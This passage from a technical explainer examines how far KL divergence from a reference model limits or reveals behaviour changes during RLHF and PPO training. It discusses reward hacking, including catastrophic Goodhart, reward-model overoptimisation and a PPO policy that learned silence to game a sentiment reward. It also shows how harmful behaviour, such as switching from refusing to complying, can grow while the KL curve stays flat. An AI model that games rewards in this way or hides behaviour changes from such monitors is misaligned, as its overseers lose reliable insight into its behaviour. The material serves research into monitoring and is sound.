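All four models have nearly the same KL, but two translate better than the original and two translate much worse. The formula makes this less surprising, because reversing a small update leaves its KL unchanged but, to first order, turns a gain on the task into an equal loss.

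The paper's subtitle overstates its results by claiming that only direction matters. In another experiment, on scientific questions, Yuan and colleagues found that training separate groups of layers worked better at low KL, while training one continuous block worked better at high KL, so distance mattered too. They also measure KL in the opposite direction, from the original model to the trained one, though the two versions are nearly equal for small changes.

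The geometry applies equally to PPO, though the numbers probably don't carry over. The comparison uses finished models from separate runs, so it doesn't show that a single PPO run would move from a good direction to a bad one at constant KL.

### Comparing the policy with its own past

Detecting movement along such a surface requires comparing the policy with an earlier version of itself. In their summarisation experiments, Çağatan and Akgün logged both the update KL and the reference KL, and put the KL penalty in the reward, as PPO does.

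In well-tuned runs with a KL penalty, the reference KL rose quickly at first and then slowly, and the update KL stayed bounded. In the runs that rewarded entropy instead, the update KL kept growing, even when the runs looked healthy early on and despite much lower learning rates. Narrowing the clip range to 0.0001 didn't prevent this growth in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to a restoring force. As the policy drifts from the reference model, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back, while an entropy reward does not pull it back. The contrast was consistent across their single-seed runs.

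Growing update KL was a warning sign in these experiments, but some runs with a relaxed penalty eventually over-optimised even though their update KL stayed bounded.

The update KL also doesn't measure the direction of each update. Suppose a policy makes 100 updates, each with an update KL of 0.0002 nats. If they all point the same way, the KL from the starting policy reaches about 2 nats, because KL grows with the square of the distance. If their directions are unrelated, it reaches only about 0.02 nats.

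An engineer can distinguish the two by comparing checkpoints that are further apart, using $\text{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{t-k})$, the divergence of the policy at update $t$ from the policy $k$ updates earlier. The estimate is computed like the reference KL, with the earlier checkpoint in place of the reference model. TRL saves a checkpoint every 500 steps by default, so the earlier versions are usually available.

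This comparison is most informative when repeated for several values of $k$. If the divergence keeps growing as the checkpoints get further apart, the policy is still moving away from where it was. If the divergence soon levels off at a small value, the policy is only fluctuating around one point. For example, two checkpoints 1,000 updates apart might both have a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference model. If the divergence between them is 6 nats, the policy has moved a long way during the plateau. If it is 0.05 nats, the policy has barely moved on the prompts used for the comparison.

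## How much behaviour can change at a given KL

The level at which the reference KL settles limits how much the policy's behaviour can have changed since training began, and it is often the only figure available without the extra work of comparing checkpoints. The limit is strict at a few hundredths of a nat and almost disappears at several nats, where many PPO runs level off.

### Limits that cover every behaviour

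Take a behaviour to be any property that a response either has or lacks, such as refusing the request or citing an invented source. Suppose a share $q$ of the reference model's responses has it, and a share $p$ of the policy's. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the difference:

$$|p - q| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

At a KL of 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any behaviour's frequency to about 7 percentage points. The limit is 22 points at 0.1 nats, 50 points at 0.5 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, so the inequality rules nothing out from 2 nats upwards. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which has $\sqrt{1 - e^{-\text{KL}}}$ on the right-hand side, is tighter above about 1.6 nats and always stays below 1. It helps little in practice, because it still allows a change of 93 points at 2 nats and 99.998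 points at 10 nats.

Two checkpoints on a plateau can differ from each other by up to twice this limit, because a behaviour may have become more common in one and less common in the other. If both have a reference KL of $K$, they can differ by at most $\sqrt{2K}$, which reaches 100 percentage points at only 0.5 nats. In the yes/no example, a policy that answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time both have a KL of 0.37 nats. They differ by 80 points, close to the limit of 86.

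Pinsker's inequality also applies to the update KL. An update KL of 0.0002 nats limits the change in the probability of any behaviour to 1 percentage point per update, but a hundred such updates could add up to 100 points.

All these limits are calculated from the KL of whole responses. If Chen and colleagues' average reference KL of 0.0084 is for whole responses, the frequency of any behaviour can change by at most 6.5 percentage points, but if it is a per-token average over 200-token responses, the limit is 92 points.

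The limits also hold only for the prompts on which the trainer measured the KL. *TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to argue that KL from the starting model limits forgetting, meaning the loss of abilities that the model had before training. For a test scored between 0 and 1, it shows that the average score can change by at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$, where the KL is averaged over the test's prompts. This bound is twice as large as it needs to be. More seriously, the theorem requires the KL on the test's prompts, but the paper's experiments computed it on prompts from the training task. A PPO log has the same problem because it covers only training prompts.

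### The minimum cost of changing one behaviour

Pinsker's inequality ignores how common the behaviour was to begin with. Taking that into account gives an exact minimum. Divide all possible responses into those that have the behaviour and those that lack it. The KL divergence then splits into three parts:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} + p\,\text{KL}_{\text{with}} + (1-p)\,\text{KL}_{\text{without}}$$

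The last two terms compare the policy with the reference model inside each group. They are never negative, so the sum of the first two terms is the least KL needed to move the behaviour's frequency from $q$ to $p$. A policy achieves this minimum if it multiplies the reference model's probability by $p/q$ for every response with the behaviour and by $(1-p)/(1-q)$ for every other response.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same construction in a proof and shows that a policy that writes one token at a time can produce the required distribution. If $p$, $q$ and KL are all averaged over the same prompts, the average KL still cannot be lower than the formula gives for the average $p$ and $q$.

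| Frequency in the reference model | Frequency in the policy | Minimum KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.006 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.082 |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1 in a million | 100% | 13.8 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.004 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.105 |

Introducing a rare behaviour can add little to the KL because only the responses that contain it become much more likely. Raising a behaviour from one in a million responses to 1 per cent multiplies its frequency by 10,000, which adds 9.2 nats to the log ratio of each response that contains it, but only 1 per cent of responses do. Removing a behaviour also adds little, because the remaining responses become only slightly more likely. If 10 per cent of responses disappear, the others only have to become 11 per cent more likely.

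These increases in KL are small compared with the noise in a KL curve. The ten-thousandfold increase raises KL by 0.08 nats, half the standard deviation that Amini and colleagues found with 512 responses. With a batch of 64 responses, the standard deviation of the KL estimate would be about 0.45 nats, and drawing new prompts for each batch adds more variation. An engineer could detect a rise of 0.08 nats by averaging a hundred batches, but could not tell what caused it, since a slight change in phrasing across all responses can raise KL just as much.

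The table gives the KL needed to change a behaviour when the policy starts from the reference model. When KL is on a plateau, a behaviour can still change if the policy moves back towards the reference model in some other respect. A given KL is therefore compatible with a range of frequencies for a behaviour. If the behaviour appears in 10 per cent of the reference model's responses, a KL of 0.105 nats allows any frequency from zero to about 26 per cent. At 10 nats, a behaviour that started at one in a million could appear in 76 per cent of responses.

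A PPO run that makes one behaviour more common usually also changes the wording, length and tone of responses, and each of these changes adds to the KL. The table therefore shows the minimum KL that a change in behaviour requires, and the KL in a real run is usually higher.

### Limits on the score

A similar limit applies to averages such as the mean score. For one prompt, let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores $s$ of the reference model's responses. If the scores follow a normal distribution, then

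$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[s(y)] - \mu \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof for a simplified model of preference learning, and its steps carry over directly. For any positive number $t$, a standard inequality for KL divergence gives

$$t\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s] - \mu\big) \le \text{KL} + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{t(s-\mu)}\big] = \text{KL} + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

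Dividing by $t$ and setting $t = \sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}/\sigma$, which minimizes the right-hand side, gives the limit. At 10 nats and σ = 1, the limit is 4.47. The best policy in the earlier example achieved this gain, so the limit cannot be lowered for normally distributed scores.

The proof works for any numerical property of a response, including its quality as judged by people, so it limits how much that quality can improve or deteriorate. The limit depends heavily on how often the reference model produces extreme values. If scores follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy at 10 nats gains 12.6, compared with 4.47 for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

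KL does not limit the mean score when the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy then reaches any mean score, however high, at a KL as close to zero as you like. Their construction raises the probability of scores above a threshold $T$ to $c/T$, where $c$ is a constant. Those responses add at least $c$ to the mean, and the KL approaches zero as $T$ grows.

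Suppose the reference model scores above $T$ with probability $1/T^3$, for any $T$ above 1. The policy below raises this probability to $10/T$.

| Threshold | Frequency in the reference model | Frequency in the policy | Gain in mean score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

In the second row, 99,999 responses out of 100,000 come from essentially the same distribution as before. If the extreme scores are errors of the reward model, the mean score has risen sharply but the policy is no more useful than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

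The theorem shows that such policies exist, but whether PPO finds one depends on the training dynamics. The reference model would almost certainly not produce a one-in-$10^{18}$ response by chance during a run, so the policy would have to reach it through a series of more common responses with rising scores.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found none. When the larger model scored 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, the scores were approximately normal. In a search for token sequences with extreme scores, the highest score was 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Using that highest-scoring sequence in 1 per cent of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean score by about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and reward models have changed since 2024.

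Light-tailed reward errors do not guarantee a good result either, because the errors may depend on the quality of the response. Kwa and colleagues prove that a weaker KL penalty leads to ever higher true quality if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They also describe a case without independence, where the reward model is right on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on mediocre responses. Selecting for very high scores then picks mediocre responses with large positive errors, so true quality ends up no better than average. Zheng and colleagues' reward model made related errors, giving higher scores to long answers that contained invented facts.

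Kwa and colleagues argue that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the mean score can keep rising even in runs that cap KL or use a controller to hold it at a target. This can happen if reward hacking (exploiting those errors) becomes more severe in the few responses that contain it. The policy can offset the added KL by giving up quality elsewhere, so its behaviour would get worse at constant KL. They based this argument on a toy model and did not test it in training.

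### Quality and KL in PPO experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of how true quality changes with KL. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so Gao et al. replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train GPT-3 policies, most of them with 1.2 billion parameters, to raise a smaller model's score, while the gold model scored the policies' responses as a stand-in for human judgement.

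The score from the smaller model kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in gold score followed

$$R = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores held up for longer. With invented constants of $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, the gain would be 0.85 at 10 nats, peak at 0.90 at 20 nats, fall to 0.83 at 40 nats and reach zero at 148 nats. The peak is broad, so a policy can quadruple its KL with little change in average quality. And a plateau at 40 nats would look the same on the dashboard whether the peak was at 20 nats or at 80.

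Within one method, KL was informative about the gold score. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL, and the fitted curves predicted gold scores at KL values beyond the range used to fit them.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL is approximately $\log n - (n-1)/n$. PPO reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and also for the same amount of over-optimisation. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across algorithms. Some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either score, and very small, well-targeted changes could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

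One example from the paper shows that KL is only a loose guide to how much a response's content changes. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the reward model has 12 million parameters. With $n = 10$, or about 1.4 nats, the selected answer is "A sponge", which is correct. With $n = 100$, the KL is 2.2 nats higher, at 3.6, and the selected answer is a nonsensical sentence about a tornado, which the reward model scores higher and the gold model much lower. With $n = 1{,}000$, the KL rises another 2.3 nats to 5.9, but the answer is the same. This is one draw on one prompt, and averages over many prompts were much smoother.

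Most of the PPO runs in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" had no KL penalty. Adding one made the gold score level off earlier but did not change the relation between gold score and KL. The paper describes the effect as akin to early stopping and warns that it may be sensitive to the training settings.

A reader later asked whether an unpenalised policy stopped at a certain KL has learned much the same thing as a penalised policy that settles there. An author replied that they had only observed that the gold-score curves overlapped. He had no data to hand on how similar two such policies were, and he was less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper. Two policies with the same gold score and KL could therefore behave differently, and the experiment did not measure by how much.

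These experiments used GPT-3-era models and a gold model in place of people, but later work has found a similar pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for response length changed models' win rates at a given KL, so KL alone did not determine quality there. The correction did not prevent over-optimisation.

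Aouad and colleagues add the amount of preference data to the picture. In their theoretical model, the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget. Once KL exceeds the logarithm, further movement cannot be relied on to improve quality, because the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are good. With 100,000 comparisons and $p$ = 0.001, this happens at 5.3 nats, and doubling the data raises the threshold by only 0.7 nats.

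The numbers don't carry over directly to a real run, because in the theoretical model comparing two responses gives no information about any third response, while an actual reward model generalises. The theorem also explains only why quality would level off, not why it would fall.

To test the predicted dependence on data, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model with noise-free labels, the best achievable gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992. Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 0.990, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, with KL values of up to about 8 nats for best-of-n, and left policy training to future work. PPO uses KL less efficiently, so it would probably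 need more KL to reach the same quality.

### Where KL predicts forgetting

KL does have a record of predicting forgetting, one broad kind of behaviour change. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which used a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with dozens of hyperparameter settings. They then tested what each model had forgotten on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming.

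At the same performance on the new task, GRPO caused much less forgetting. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, computed on prompts from the new task. The size of the weight changes, their sparsity and the rank of the gradients did not predict it consistently. Surprisingly, KL on mathematics problems predicts losses in common-sense reasoning. This is useful because no one can list and test every earlier ability of a language model.

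The cleanest evidence comes from a small network that Shenfeld and colleagues trained to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even. The network had also learned to classify images of clothing, and they measured how much of that skill it lost. Many labellings of the digits were equally correct, because the network could call a 4 any even digit. A quadratic curve in KL explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting across supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They then calculated the correct labelling with the lowest KL and fine-tuned a network on it. That network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that low KL, rather than reinforcement learning itself, protected the old skill.

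For the language models, the quadratic curve explained 71 per cent of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes only the small network's figure of 0.96, but presents it as a result across several kinds of training.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) suggests that noise may not be the whole explanation. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and the drop on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation. A larger KL did not always come with more forgetting. However, each KL estimate used only 100 examples, so noise lowered this correlation too, by an unknown amount.

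Khan and colleagues also found that models further from the original forgot more, but much of this relationship came from a gap between two clusters of models. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, supervised fine-tuning cut the score on a science benchmark from 80.5 to 42.7 per cent, while GRPO left it at 80.2. KL clearly separates these two outcomes, but this is weaker evidence that KL can rank two checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run, where both KL and forgetting are small.

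None of these experiments used PPO with a learned reward model. The relation held across quite different training methods, so it probably extends to PPO in some form, but the direction of the KL needs attention. Shenfeld and colleagues measured $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the original model's responses. A PPO trainer logs $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the policy's. The two can differ widely when a behaviour disappears or comes from almost nowhere:

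| Change | KL that PPO logs (nats) | KL in *RL's Razor* (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 1 in a million | 0.105 | 1.06 |
| From 1 in a million to 10% | 1.06 | 0.105 |

Forgetting often means that a behaviour of the original model has become rare. In this example, the KL in *RL's Razor* is ten times as sensitive to this change as the KL on a PPO dashboard. An engineer who wants to use the paper's result should therefore compute the KL in the same direction as Shenfeld and colleagues did, by sampling responses from the reference model.

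### Average forgetting and a single behaviour

KL can predict average forgetting well but fail to reveal a change in a particular behaviour. A forgetting score averages thousands of answers over several benchmarks. Training that produces a large KL changes many of those answers, and the gains and losses partly cancel, so the average can track KL fairly closely. A single behaviour may contribute very little to either KL or the average.

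Suppose policy A has a reference KL of 2 nats and shows some harmful behaviour once in a million responses, as the reference model does. Policy B is the same as A in 99 per cent of responses. In the other 1 per cent, it gives a response with the harmful behaviour, drawn from the responses of that kind that the reference model could have written. B's KL is then the KL of a mixture:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_B \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le 0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 13.8 \approx 2.12$$

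It also cannot be below about 2.06 nats. On any benchmark scored from 0 to 100, the average scores of A and B differ by at most 1 point. Both policies would lie on the same forgetting curve, well within the scatter that Shenfeld and colleagues found for language models, even though the harmful behaviour is 10,000 times as common in B.

Policies A and B have almost the same KL and average forgetting, so we could not use KL to distinguish them even if it predicted average forgetting perfectly. But in a service that handles a million requests a day, A would produce the harmful response about once a day and B about 10,000 times.

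## Changes confined to a few tokens or a few prompts

Policy B in the last example showed its new behaviour in only 1 per cent of responses. Training can also concentrate a change in a few tokens of a response that determine how the rest continues, or on a few prompts that start to get a different kind of answer. The reference KL sums over tokens and averages over prompts, so a large change in a few places and a small change everywhere can produce the same value.

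### How many tokens training changes

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, measured how widely RLVR spreads its changes over a response. They took solutions that a trained model had written to competition maths problems. At every position they compared that model's next-token distribution with the original model's, given the same preceding text. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares both distributions with their average $M$:

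$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{RL}} \,\|\, M)$$

JS divergence is the same in both directions and can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats. In the earlier yes/no example it is 0.10 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.37. For larger changes, KL keeps growing while JS levels off. If a token's probability rises from 0.01 to 1, KL is 4.6 nats and JS is 0.67. If it rises from one in a million to 1, KL triples to 13.8 nats, but JS rises only to 0.69. JS is therefore good for counting the positions that changed, but the paper's JS figures can't be converted into KL.

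Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with relatives of PPO. One used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping bound. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter constraints. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the JS divergence from the original model was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of token positions for DAPO and more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed far more positions, so fine-tuning doesn't always produce such sparse changes.

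The changed positions were most common near the start of a response, with a smaller rise near the end. The kind of word was a poor predictor of change. "The" was among the most frequent words at changed positions, but most occurrences of "the" were unchanged. With SimpleRL, the changes fell mainly where the original model was uncertain, which agrees with *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. DAPO also changed some of the original model's confident predictions.

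Even where the distributions differed clearly (a JS divergence above 0.1), the trained model's most likely token was already among the original model's top three in over 80 per cent of positions for DAPO and over 90 per cent for SimpleRL. Only about 5 per cent of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had started with a probability below 0.01. Such changes add little KL. Raising a token's probability from 0.2 to 1, for example, adds 1.6 nats.

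### Swapping tokens between two models

If training changed only a few tokens, it may have done little, or those tokens may matter a lot. To find out which, Meng and colleagues had one model write a response and let a second model choose some of the tokens. At each position, they computed the JS divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. If it was above a fixed threshold, the second model chose the next token, and the first model then continued from the resulting text.

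In the forward direction of the experiment, the original model generated the text and the trained model replaced some of its tokens; in the reverse direction, the models switched roles. The table gives the accuracy without and with the swaps, and the share of tokens that the swaps changed, excluding cases where both models picked the same token.

| Trained model and test | Tokens swapped into the original model's text | Accuracy (%) | Tokens swapped into the trained model's text | Accuracy (%) |
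|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 3.9% | 8.2 to over 25 | 5.0% | 25.5 to under 8.3 |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 7.8% | 8.2 to over 44 | 10.1% | 44.8 to under 8.5 |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 1.5% | 5.3 to over 14 | 4.7% | 12.7 to under 4 |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 6.5% | 5.0 to over 33 | 9.9% | 32.0 to under 4.5 |

In the first row, 38 tokens per response were enough to raise the original model to the trained model's accuracy, and 29 were enough to undo that gain. The DAPO model had gained more accuracy, and recovering its gain took 280 tokens per response.

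Meng and colleagues also capped the number of swaps and let the main model finish alone once the cap was reached. Accuracy rose or fell gradually as the cap increased, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. Most of the original model's substitutes looked reasonable to a reader, but a wording that seems interchangeable with another can still lead to different reasoning, because the model conditions everything that follows on it.

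The forward result is a little less surprising than it looks, because the procedure runs the trained model at every position and uses its choice wherever the two models disagree by more than the threshold. The mixture is therefore bound to resemble the trained model. The experiment does show that disagreements below the threshold hardly matter for accuracy, and that those above it are few. It doesn't show that anyone could find those tokens without the trained model. In one case the mixture did better than the trained model, scoring over 14 per cent against 12.7 on AIME 2025, but that test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points.

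A further experiment gives weaker support to the view that a few tokens drive the gains. Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO and found that giving more weight to the advantages of tokens whose distributions were changing most raised average accuracy on three maths tests from 42.5 to 45.1 per cent. They take this as support for the view, but giving more weight to the tokens that were changing least raised accuracy almost as much, to 44.9 per cent.

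### What a few changed tokens do to the KL curve

Suppose a 1,000-token response has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats at each of 40 positions and zero at the other 960. Its response-level KL is 20 nats, and its mean per-token KL is 0.02 nats. A policy that differs from the reference by 0.02 nats at every position gives the same two values, so neither value shows whether the policy changed substantially at a few positions or slightly at all of them.

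The per-token figure is the more misleading of the two, because dividing by length makes a decisive change look negligible. For example, a reference model might refuse a harmful request 99 per cent of the time, with the first token determining whether it refuses. If training reverses the odds, so that the policy complies 99 per cent of the time but writes both refusals and compliant answers as the reference would, the KL for that prompt is 4.5 nats. Over a 300-token response, that averages 0.015 nats per token.

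All of this evidence about tokens comes from RLVR. PPO has the same clipped objective, and some of the results suggest that its default settings would make changes even sparser. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with upper clipping limits of 1.2, which is TRL's default, and 1.28. The 1.2 limit changed fewer positions but changed the most affected ones more. Using a reward model could have the opposite effect, because it may give higher scores to a certain length or tone, which affects tokens throughout a response, whereas a program that checks answers scores only the final result.

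In that study, JS divergence from the original model rose throughout training across checkpoints of a DAPO run, fastest at the positions that had already changed most. An average would have risen too, though less steeply than at those positions, so these concentrated changes did not occur under a flat curve either.

### A single cost for a lasting change

Once a response has taken an unusual turn, the reference model would often continue it the same way the policy does, so the tokens after the turn add almost nothing to the response-level KL.

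For example, suppose the reference model starts an odd pattern in one response out of 1,000 but, once the pattern has begun, continues it with a probability of 0.999 at each token. If a policy always starts the pattern and never leaves it, its KL divergence from the reference model is 6.9 nats at the start of the pattern and 0.001 nats at each token after that. The total is 7.0 nats for a 100-token response and 7.9 nats for a 1,000-token one. Per-token KL falls from 0.07 to 0.008 nats, although the pattern fills almost the whole response in both cases.

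Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) observed this in a PPO experiment in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. The reference model was the base version of Mixtral, which only predicts text.

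The team first tried the usual fixed KL penalty but couldn't find a coefficient that worked. The penalty stopped restraining the policy once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty strong enough to restrain it kept it from learning anything. They replaced the penalty with a hard budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. A small trainable network on top of the frozen Mixtral output a next-token distribution and set how much of the remaining budget to use on that token. The program then mixed this distribution with Mixtral's own in the proportion that gave exactly that divergence. After each token, it subtracted the log ratio of the two probabilities from the budget.

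The policies learned to say almost nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a conversation of empty lines leaves room for many replies. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy used much of it in the first few turns to get both speakers to be silent. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying quiet added very little KL divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into 256 tokens, and almost all of the KL divergence this added came at the switch. With 10 nats, the policy didn't have enough budget to change the spacing and didn't always manage to stay silent, but it used nearly all of its budget trying to.

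In one conversation, the student said they hadn't wanted to bother the teacher, and the teacher didn't answer, which was bad teaching. Cohen and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts from the trained policies and from the base model.

| Comparison | Judged better (%) | Judged more complex and unpredictable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3 against 84.7 | 29.0 against 71.0 |
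| 20 nats against base model | 11.3 against 88.7 | 4.0 against 96.0 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 against 82.3 | 14.3 against 85.7 |

The team then doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and trained further with the same total budgets, which halved the budget per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat policy and rose for the 20-nat policy. Cohen and colleagues conclude that engineers should think in terms of total KL, not KL per token. Budgets of 10 nats over 256 tokens and 20 nats over 512 tokens both average about 0.04 nats per token, but the second policy gave empty replies more often.

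In this experiment, a budget limited the total KL. The budget reached its final value halfway through the main training run, and from then on a plot of total KL could not have risen above it. The plot would not have shown whether the policy had used 10 nats on slightly warmer phrasing or on refusing to speak.

The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, and the researchers discarded one of the four because the policy hadn't learned to collect much reward. PPO trained only a single layer on top of Mixtral, whereas RLHF normally adjusts the language model itself. The reward was also crude, and a good reward model would probably give silence a low score. The calculation of a one-time increase in KL divergence should still carry over, since it depends only on how readily the reference model continues a pattern once it has begun.

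### When the reference model is itself an imitation

A 10-nat budget seems strict when compared with human behaviour. A policy that always does something has a KL of 10 nats from a reference that does it once in about 22,000 cases. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to predict.

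This is possible because small KL divergences don't add up as ordinary distances do. Suppose a careful person never does X, the reference model does X once in a million cases, and the policy is identical to the reference model. The policy's KL from the reference is zero, and the person's KL from the reference is about 0.000001 nats, but the policy's KL from the person is infinite because the policy sometimes does X. Training a model on human text reduces the person's KL from the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's KL from the person is small.

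Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem in which the reference model is an ideal imitator. The imitator starts with every computer program that might describe the demonstrator's behaviour, gives shorter programs more initial weight, and drops those that its observations contradict. They prove that after an event that has never happened before, such as the first time a conversation contains a particular combination of circumstances, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward at a KL from the imitator that depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the reward.

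The proof builds on programs that behave well until the event happens. For every program the imitator considers, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions up to the event and pursues the reward afterwards. Because the event is new, no past observation tells the two apart, so the imitator can't rule out the second. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the first one's weight. Adding up over all programs, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least that share of its predictions, and therefore

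$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{imitator}) \le \Delta \log 2$$

With Δ = 30 bits, the limit is 20.8 nats. The formula printed in the paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it. When KL is in nats, this makes the limit about twice as high as it needs to be, but it doesn't affect the argument.

The limit doesn't include the length of the response or the amount of data the imitator has seen. More data helps only indirectly, by making Δ larger, because the more the imitator has observed, the more complicated an event must be to count as new. Cohen and colleagues prove that Δ grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can also copy the imitator, without adding any KL, until something new happens and then use its whole KL budget.

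They propose keeping KL as the measure and changing the reference. A limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, would be worse, because the best policy under such a limit puts all of its added probability on reward-maximising actions, even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person. A finite KL at least rules out anything to which the reference gives zero probability. Their new reference is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it and, with the remaining probability, asks a person for help. With high probability, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. The policy's KL from the demonstrator is then no larger than its KL from the imitator.

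Nobody knows how to compute that imitator at a practical scale, so the proposal remains untested. The theorem is also about an ideal that no language model matches, and Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't validate it directly. One step in the argument is that near-optimal behaviour tends to be simple to describe. Silence was simple and probably optimal for this reward, but its optimality wasn't what made it simple, so the experiment doesn't confirm that step. It does support the other step, that a predictive model gives simple but unnatural behaviour more probability than people would, and that reinforcement learning can find such behaviour.

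### Changes on a few prompts

Averaging over prompts can hide a change even when the response-level KL is correct. If $D(x)$ is the share of training prompts of type $x$, the curve shows

$$\overline{\text{KL}} = \sum_x D(x)\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

If one prompt in 1,000 triggers a new behaviour that raises the KL divergence on that prompt by 10 nats, the average KL rises by only 0.01 nats. Yet a KL of 10 nats is enough for the policy to always give a response that the reference model would give about once in 22,000 samples.

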